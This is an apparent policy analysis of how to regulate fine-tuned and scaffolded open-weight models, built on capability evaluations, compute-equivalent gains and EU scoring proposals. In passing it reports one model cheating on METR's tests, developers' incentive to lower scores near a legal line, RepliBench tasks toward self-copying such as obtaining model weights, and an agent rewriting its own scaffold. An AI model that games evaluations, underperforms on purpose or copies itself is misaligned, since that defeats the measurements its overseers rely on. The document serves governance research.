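OpenAI compared fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss model with several other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially, but it still did worse than o3 on almost all of OpenAI's own biology tests and was about level with o3 on a set of outside tests. Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, where neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

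Wallace and colleagues did not test AI-research skill. OpenAI's safety framework tracks a third category, self-improvement, but they left it out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a high level and that a modest amount of fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. They also did not test whether a modified model could acquire resources or copy itself. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about the two capabilities that matter most in proposals for designation.

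The cybersecurity results offer some indirect support for OpenAI's judgement. Most of the failures occurred because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked hacking skills. These weaknesses would also hold back a model doing AI research. But the model was fine-tuned to solve security puzzles. A modifier who trained a model on long software projects, as the start-up did, would directly address those weaknesses.

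Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated what a modifier could achieve, because their training data covered only some of the relevant skills and their scaffolds were basic. Other researchers had obtained better results with scaffolds that track progress and hand subtasks to other agents.

They also tried spending more inference compute. Having the model answer biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not help. Repeated attempts at security puzzles did help, because a solver can tell when an attempt has worked, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the hardest set. This counts against the single exchange rate that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for most tasks, because the value of extra attempts depends heavily on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer.

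### Regulating large companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make coverage depend on the company. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a law could use spending on computing power instead. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because companies' budgets change more slowly than their models. It would also spare small firms and let regulators concentrate on the few developers at the frontier.

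People who want to keep capability tests out of the trigger compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI developer is like a bank because it keeps changing its models and running them. Some of its risks also don't come from any single model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or two models might be dangerous only when they work together.

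Company-based rules also cover small models from large laboratories. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have been below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Their trigger would have covered OpenAI whatever the model's size. The same applies to the internal research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

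The start-up's fine-tuning run, by contrast, would have cost roughly $500,000 at the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, one two-thousandth of the spending trigger. The proposal aims in part to leave out firms of that size. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the most advanced systems, which only a handful of rich companies can build, and they accept that rules for models may still have a smaller role. Their argument is convincing for new capabilities, but it offers no way to deal with an old capability that has become cheap.

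The legislation that Anthropic's chief executive outlined in November 2026 also centres on companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.

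The speed limit deals with AI-research skill without requiring anyone to measure it first. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in its own AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Anthropic's wider proposals still include tests, but as a duty of companies that the law already covers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for loss of control, automated AI research, and cyber and biological risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that frontier developers should publish summaries of their results and regularly hire independent evaluators.

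The wait may not achieve much, even at large companies. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add a waiting period to a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because a company can keep doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These numbers depend on one forecasting model, but the same reasoning applies to derivatives. A waiting period for frontier companies would not slow a small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for AI research and starts using it the same day.

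Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, who are more open to it, take control of both chambers in January.

### Better methods and developers out of reach

Supporters of designation have a strong argument against relying on pre-release testing. The developer tests an open-weight model once, with the methods it has at the time, while modifiers can keep working on the weights for years. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with 2025 reinforcement learning methods and simple scaffolds. Someone who downloads the same weights in 2027 can use newer methods, better scaffolds and training data from much stronger models.

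A safety margin helps only if the developer can guess how large it should be. Suppose the most dangerous version a developer can produce completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and regulators would be alarmed at 50%. Nobody can say on release day whether that 30-point margin is enough, because two years of progress might add 10 points or 40. The developer could repeat the test every six months and warn people if the score rose too far, but it could not take back the weights.

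Developers who ignore the rules are also a problem. Wallace and colleagues found that, on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Their comparison included models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. If OpenAI had not released gpt-oss, a modifier could have started from one of those. OpenAI took this into account when judging how much risk its release would add. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if each adds only a little.

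Designation would only partly solve this problem. It is no easier to enforce against a foreign laboratory or an anonymous uploader, and Ansari found no way of controlling models in use that was adequate against a highly capable state. But a regulator can act against a company in its own territory that modifies a foreign model and sells the result. If a Berlin firm turned a Chinese open-weight model into a dangerous agent, pre-release duties would depend on the Chinese developer's cooperation, and a spending trigger of $1 billion would not cover the firm. Designation would at least let the Commission impose duties on it.

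## How much fine-tuning and scaffolding add

Designating the Berlin firm would make sense only if its work made the Chinese model noticeably more dangerous. If fine-tuning and scaffolds add little capability, regulators can test each base model once and ignore its derivatives. Researchers can measure how much they add by running the same test on a base model before and after fine-tuning it or changing its scaffold.

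### Tests of autonomy and AI-research skill

The best-known measure of autonomy is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Agents attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. METR also pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent runs, and agents usually work several times faster than people.

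To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Three other tests, RE-Bench, MLE-bench and RepliBench, measure skills closer to AI research or self-copying. Some of the tasks in METR's suite come from RE-Bench, while the other two tests are separate from the suite.

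| Test | What the agent must do | Scoring | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (METR) | 228 technical tasks, from very short ones to more than 16 hours | Success or failure | Professionals' times, but mostly estimates for tasks of eight hours or more |
| RE-Bench (METR, 2024) | Seven open-ended research problems, such as making a training program faster | Improvement on a starting solution | Experts working on the same problems, usually for eight hours |
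| MLE-bench (OpenAI, 2024) | 75 past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle | Bronze, silver or gold medal | The original contestants |
| RepliBench (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) | Steps towards self-copying, such as renting servers and obtaining model weights | Share of attempts that succeed | Easier and harder versions of tasks instead of human times |

When RE-Bench appeared, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. On RepliBench, the best model of early 2025 succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each.

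Models have improved so much since then that METR's time-horizon tasks are no longer hard enough to tell the best ones apart. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how testers counted its cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

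METR now also uses harder tests. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 at work with checkable answers, largely because Mythos 5.2 had a strong result on the same task. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

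Models are weaker at work that takes judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November with new tasks, which included designing an evaluation of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Still, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

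Models also do worse on ordinary office work than on benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures companies published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

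A higher score on most of these tests therefore means a model has become better at well-defined technical work. Renting a server and copying files to it mostly requires this skill, because the model can check whether each step succeeded. AI research also requires choosing which experiments are worth running, and there is much less evidence about that skill.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

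Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. Suppose a model trained with C operations scores 40% on a test, and a new scaffold raises its score to 55%. If a model without the scaffold would need C′ operations to reach 55%, the *compute-equivalent gain* is

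C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold raised that score as much as five times the training compute would have done.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is Toolformer, a version of the open-weight model GPT-J that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and the fine-tuning added roughly 10^19, or less than 0.1%. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a little over 20 times as much as GPT-J. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Toolformer did not improve noticeably at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

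They collected fourteen such cases from other researchers' papers. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. These five show how the costs differ:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of original training compute | Inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
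| Putting GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |

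All five are far below the EU's one-third threshold for modifications. The start-up in the earlier example would need only a small gain to reach the EU's threshold for models. Its base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a gain of 5 would make its agent perform like a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times that threshold, but only on the tasks that had improved.

These numbers are more useful as history than as a guide to 2026. The definition assumes that developers use their training compute as efficiently as possible, but later research showed that GPT-3 had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. A better-planned model could have matched it with less compute, so Toolformer's true gain was probably below 20. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate. They also found that newer models gained less from being asked to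 reason step by step.

The measure is undefined for tasks that a model cannot attempt on its own. No amount of training compute would let a model without tools rent a server, so no C′ exists. Early autonomy tests had this problem. In a 2023 study that Davidson and colleagues describe, scaffolded agents could search a computer's files for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet. The scaffold let the models attempt these tasks, but how far they got depended on their own skill.

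### An agent that rewrote its own scaffold

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent improve its own scaffold while the model's weights stayed the same. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an earlier agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote the code for it. The system then tested the new agent and kept it if it could still edit code.

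The researchers tested with SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also tried the finished scaffolds on models and tests that had not been used to develop them.

| Test | Where the scaffold evolved | Model | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
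| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The successful scaffolding changes were ordinary engineering, but they added 30 points on SWE-bench without any training. They let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best.

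Some of that gain comes from fitting the scaffold to the test, since the system chose agents by their scores on SWE-bench problems and Zhang and colleagues then reported scores on the same kind of problem. Running a scaffold developed on one test on the other test gives a fairer estimate of the gain, which was 14.7 points in one direction and 4.5 in the other.

The starting point affects the measured gain even more. Zhang and colleagues made the first agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. On SWE-bench, the final agent was only about as good as the best hand-built open-source agent. A regulator who had already tested the model in that open-source agent would have seen almost no gain from the two-week run. Polyglot is a partial exception, because there the evolved agent far outscored Aider, a well-known human-made agent.

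*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. Testers would have to decide whether to examine such an agent's scaffold as it is at the start of a task or at the end.

### Replacing one good scaffold with another

A model can perform much better in a scaffold built for the task than in one that isn't. When OpenAI introduced MLE-bench in 2024, it ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds without changing the weights. The model won a medal in 8.7% of contests with AIDE, a scaffold built for this kind of contest, 4.4% with a general-purpose agent and 0.8% with an older research agent.

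METR's more recent comparison found much smaller differences. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a move from METR's own testing software, Vivaria, to a public system called Inspect. To see whether the move affected the results, METR ran five models on the same tasks in both:

| Model | 50% time horizon in Vivaria | 50% time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
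| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Neither system was better for every model. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR attributes to its scaffold, but the other differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o's result changed most, by a factor of about 1.5. Since 2023 the horizons of the best models have doubled roughly every 131 days, so a change that large equals less than three months of progress. When METR repeated the comparison with three of the models on a larger set of tasks, the results were almost identical.

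METR designed both set-ups to test models well, not to find the best possible scaffold, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a firm could achieve by spending months on a scaffold for one kind of work. But it is evidence against the idea that any new scaffold will transform a modern model. The largest gains in these experiments came from replacing a poor scaffold.

### Fine-tuning open-weight models for agent work

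Reinforcement learning can add a lot to a model that has had little training as an agent. In 2025 the research group Agentica and the company Together AI released DeepSWE, which they made by training the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software problems. The training raised the model's score on SWE-bench from about 23% to 42%. When the developers generated 16 solutions to each problem and used other models and tests to choose one, the score reached 59%.

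The training took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, those chips could have performed at most about 3.3 × 10^22 operations in that time. The formula C ≈ 6PD gives about 7 × 10^24 operations for Qwen3-32B's original training, so the modification used less than 0.5% as much. The start-up's situation is similar, although its run was about fifteen times larger.

Distillation can be even more effective. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried both methods on another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition after long reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained instead on answers selected with the help of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. A modifier who can obtain a stronger model's answers may therefore gain more than one who uses reinforcement learning on a small model.

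Neither result directly tests dangerous autonomy. SWE-bench problems are usually much shorter than a project to acquire servers and keep a copy of the model running, and competition mathematics resembles such a project even less. Both gains also came from models with plenty of room to improve. Developers now do much of this agent training themselves before they release a model, which leaves less for a modifier to add. The small cybersecurity gains from fine-tuning gpt-oss fit that explanation, since that model could already use tools.

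The gains may also be limited to tasks similar to those used in training. In Davidson and colleagues' examples, a text-retrieval system helped greatly with one collection of text and hardly at all with two others, and training a model to follow instructions did not improve its results on many language tests. A company that trains an agent to repair software should expect it to improve at that task, but would have to run other tests to learn whether the agent had also become better at designing experiments.

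### Inference compute and its plateaus

A modifier can also leave the weights alone and spend more computing power on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute, the calculation is

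24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26. Ord rounds this to 10^27 in a similar example.

Ord doubts that people can simply apply this rule to any model. Many methods of using extra inference compute reach a plateau, after which more compute brings no improvement. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's generation 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it. Getting past a plateau takes substantial research, but the leading laboratories were already making quick progress. OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without performance levelling off.

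Fine-tuning can teach a model to reason for longer and check its own work. A modifier may therefore raise a model's score only slightly on a first attempt but much more when the model has a large compute budget. A test that gives the original and modified models one short attempt each would miss most of that improvement.

According to Ord, extra inference helps most with problems that have checkable answers or take people a long time, including much programming and some AI research. The user pays for it on every task, so Ord expects open-weight models that rely on it to be less attractive and less dangerous than equally capable models that need little inference. If a normal attempt costs 10 cents, an attempt with 10,000 times the compute costs $1,000. That would be too expensive for most daily work, but it offers little protection against someone who needs an agent to succeed only once.

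### How large a gain would matter

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and a modifier has to close that gap before producing a capability that no existing model has. If the lag is six months and time horizons double every 131 days, the closed model's horizon will be about 2.6 times as long. Switching between METR's two set-ups would not close that gap, since the largest difference between them was a factor of 1.5. DeepSWE's 19-point gain might have been enough, but nobody can reliably convert a SWE-bench score into hours.

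A lag only delays the date when open-weight models gain a dangerous skill, and modification could bring that date forward by a few months. Modification would matter most for a base model that was already close to having the skill.

Expressing gains as multiples of a time horizon can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A scaffold that greatly lengthened an early model's horizon may do much less for a current one.

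A stronger model can still gain more from scaffolding than a weaker one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points from the evolved scaffold, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 30. A clumsy scaffold leaves more of a capable model's skill unused, so a better scaffold has more to recover. The gain is likely to shrink when the original developer has already provided good tools and trained the model to use them.

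On this evidence, three kinds of modification are unlikely to justify a new trigger by themselves: a different general-purpose scaffold, fine-tuning on a narrow subject such as contracts, and a little more agent training for a model that has already had a lot. A modified model would most plausibly cross a meaningful capability threshold if a developer took a strong base model with little agent training, trained it on a better model's outputs or on long tasks, and then ran it with a lot of inference compute. This could take less than 1% of the original training compute. It should make the model better at work that can be checked, such as managing servers and writing training code, but the case that it would produce a capable independent researcher is weak.

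No published experiment has combined all these changes on tests of autonomy and AI research. A suitable experiment would compare an open-weight model with three modified versions, two trained with reinforcement learning at 1% and 6% of the original compute and one distilled from a stronger model. Researchers would run all four models in a plain scaffold, the best public scaffold and one built for the model. With METR's usual six attempts at each of 228 tasks, these 12 combinations would take about 16,000 runs. Researchers would also need to vary the inference budget, keep the test tasks out of the training data, and add research problems that require judgement.

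Testing the original and modified models on the same tasks would remove one source of error from the comparison. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible mistakes in the human completion times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such mistakes would affect both models in much the same way, so the ratio of their horizons would be more reliable than either horizon alone.

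The experiment should include an unmodified model trained with about ten times as much compute. If the 6% version in the best public scaffold matched that model on long autonomous tasks, a compute threshold would treat two similarly capable models very differently. If the 6% version improved only on the kind of software problem it was trained on, regulators could reasonably focus on testing base models.

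## How test scores could be turned into a legal line

Even if that experiment showed a large gain, regulators would still have to choose the tests, combine the results and decide how high a modified model must score before the law covers it. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out one way to do this. It is one of the JRC's six expert reports on classifying models and deals with the "high-impact capabilities" that put a model in the AI Act's upper tier. It leaves open whether the Commission should use the method to classify models.

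### One score from several tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues start from existing benchmarks. They look for tests that are widely accepted, public and affordable, and that cover different skills. A test should also not be *saturated*, which happens when the best models get almost everything right. They suggest six:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects, with ten possible answers to each question |
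| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 problems) | Repairing real software |
| MLE-bench ("lite" version) | Machine-learning contests |

A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so a single number can summarize most of the results. *Principal component analysis*, a statistical method, finds that number by choosing the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between models.

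Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models, using the first four benchmarks. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the average score on each and dividing by how widely the scores varied. The best single number then captured 69% of the variation between models. It gave the four tests nearly equal importance, from 23% to 26% each. For ordinary scores between 0 and 1, the formula is

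Score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

where K is the score on MMLU-Pro (knowledge), S is the score on GPQA-diamond (science), M is the score on MATH level 5 and H is the score on HumanEval.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because models' scores on it were closer together, so each extra point meant more. Subtracting 5.25 gives an average model a score of about zero.

The line comes from a *reference model*, a known model whose score becomes the minimum for coverage. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration:

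2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The published figure is 0.99 because the published multipliers are rounded. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reached that line. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan thought too small for California's proposed compute threshold, ranked third.

### Where scores and compute disagree

Two open-weight models show how a capability line could change who is covered:

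| | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 71.4% | 73.2% |
| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% | 44.9% | 35.9% |
| MATH level 5 | 47.6% | 60.3% | 45.2% |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| Overall score | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Training compute | Not published | About 7.8 × 10^24 | About 3.8 × 10^25 |

The compute figures come from the formula C ≈ 6PD. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, and Meta reported about 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama used almost five times as much training compute as Qwen and is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while Qwen is below it. But Qwen scores above GPT-4o and Llama scores below it, so a regulator who switched from compute to this score would stop covering Llama and start covering Qwen.

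That supports the argument that compute is an imperfect proxy, even for unmodified models. But Qwen's lead over GPT-4o is small and depends entirely on mathematics. If Qwen had scored six points lower on MATH level 5, it would have been below the line.

Small errors matter a lot for models this close. To check their method, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to every benchmark score, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The ranking hardly changed, and their figures imply that only 9 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places. But errors of that size give the overall score a standard deviation of about 0.13. With the line fixed at 0.99, Qwen would fall below it about one time in five, and Mistral Large, which scored 0.94, would rise above it about one time in three.

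Hobbhahn and colleagues consider 2.5 points a large error, so a strict testing procedure should produce a smaller one. They specify the prompting style and ask for three runs on most of the question-and-answer tests. A regulator could also retest borderline models on new questions before deciding. Even so, a stable ranking of 33 models is weak evidence that the method would classify a borderline model correctly.

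The choice of reference model makes a much bigger difference. If the line were o1-preview's score of 2.79, only two of the 33 models would reach it. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They leave the decision to the enforcement authority because ranking models statistically doesn't settle how much capability should trigger legal duties.

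The weighting matters so little that they also offer a simpler version, in which a regulator averages the scores. That gives GPT-4o 63.8%, Qwen 64.7% and Llama 59.3%, the same order as with weighting. A company would find an average much easier to check.

### Letting weak models leave early

Running every test on every model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest three steps, with illustrative pass marks:

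1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% leaves.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. The pass marks are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining tests and calculate the overall score.

On their own data, 19 of the 33 models would leave at the first step. If a model has to pass both tests in the second step, three more would leave, including Llama 3.1 405B. The 11 that remain include all nine that reached GPT-4o's score, so the screen would have saved a lot of testing without losing any of them. (DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, was among the 19 only because it kept running out of tokens before answering.)

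A developer whose model is near the legal line has a reason to make it score low. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator got a much higher score with the same method. They also expect developers to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model. That pressure is weaker for a firm that built an agent for its own research and has no customers.

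### What happens when the tests become too easy

The tests in the worked example are now out of date. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought HumanEval might no longer distinguish between the leading models by May 2025.

A model that gets full marks on all four tests has an overall score of 4.90, the maximum, however capable it is. If one model got 94% on every test and a far stronger one got 97%, their overall scores would be 4.29 and 4.60. That gap is smaller than the one between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and some of it might come from mistakes in the answer keys.

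If the Commission kept both the old tests and the old reference model, the line would be far too low for the AI Act's purpose, because a model from 2024 is no longer close to the most advanced ones. Updating only the reference model would not solve the problem, because the old tests can't reliably distinguish today's best models from somewhat weaker ones.

The regulator therefore has to replace the tests as well. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a review every six months, which helps keep the line current but makes it harder for developers to plan around. Someone must run a wide range of models on each new set of tests, recalculate the weights and choose a new line. A score of 1.1 on the old set would have no fixed equivalent on the new one.

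Deciding when to retire a test also takes judgement. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a test as saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. But if 4% of the official answers are wrong, the best models may score no higher than about 96% and never meet that condition. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest letting the regulator lower the maximum in such cases.

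The general approach can still be used despite these problems because it doesn't depend on these particular tests. The published formula and pass marks are useful only as an illustration.

### A specialist that fails the knowledge test

A general score is a poor match for the capabilities at issue here. A modifier might take a small model and train it only to do AI research. The model could become good at running experiments while still knowing little about law, history or biology. Here are invented scores for such a specialist and for a reference model:

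| Benchmark | Reference model (invented) | AI-research specialist (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 58% |
| GPQA-diamond | 50% | 42% |
| MATH level 5 | 60% | 62% |
| HumanEval | 90% | 88% |
| SWE-bench subset | 40% | 60% |
| MLE-bench subset | 20% | 50% |
| Average of the first four | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Average of all six | 55.8% | 60.0% |

The specialist looks weaker than the reference model on the four tests in the published formula, but stronger when all six tests are counted. The three-step screen would not reveal the stronger result, because the specialist fails MMLU-Pro and is screened out before anyone runs the agent tests.

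One repair would be to let a model that failed the knowledge test still reach the final step if it did well on a small set of agent tasks. The extra testing would cost more, but the regulator could limit it to models whose makers advertise them as agents or whose published scores look unusual.

An average score can hide a dangerous strength in one area. If a fine-tuned model gains 30 points on MLE-bench and nothing on five other tests, its average across the six rises by only five points. How much this matters depends on how capable a small specialized model can become. The clearest gains from modifying small models so far have been in software repair and mathematics, which are only part of AI research.

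The start-up in the earlier example has a larger base model, so its agent might pass the knowledge test easily. But averaging the six scores would dilute what the start-up added, because almost all of it would appear in only two of them.

### When a modified model counts as new

Before the Commission could put upper-tier duties on the start-up, it would also have to find that the fine-tuning had significantly changed the base model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), from the same JRC collection, proposes two ways to measure the change in behaviour directly and leaves policymakers to set the threshold for each.

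The first compares *capability profiles*. A profile records the level a model reaches in each of four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult a task it can manage. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences:

d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

where o is the original model's level in a domain and m is the modified model's. This invented example compares three modified versions of one model:

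| | Original | Version A: trained for AI research | Version B: improved generally | Version C: compressed to run on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Domain 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Domain 3 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Domain 4 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Sum of differences | | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Largest single difference | | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the threshold for a new model were a sum of 1.2, versions B and C would count as new and version A would not. If regulators instead looked for a single difference of at least 0.8, only version A would count.

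Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it takes account of every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up. The second property is useful for open-weight models, which people often modify in chains. If three modifiers in turn each move a model 0.5 further from the original, the third version is 1.5 away and exceeds the threshold of 1.2. But this works only if regulators compare the third version with the original, because it is only 0.5 away from the version its maker downloaded.

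The largest difference looks more useful for finding dangerous specialists. But a distance alone can't identify a more dangerous model, since Version C is worse than the original at everything. Regulators would have to check the direction of the change as well as its size.

The second measure asks how often two models give the same answer to the same multiple-choice question. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement to be expected from their accuracy:

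κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

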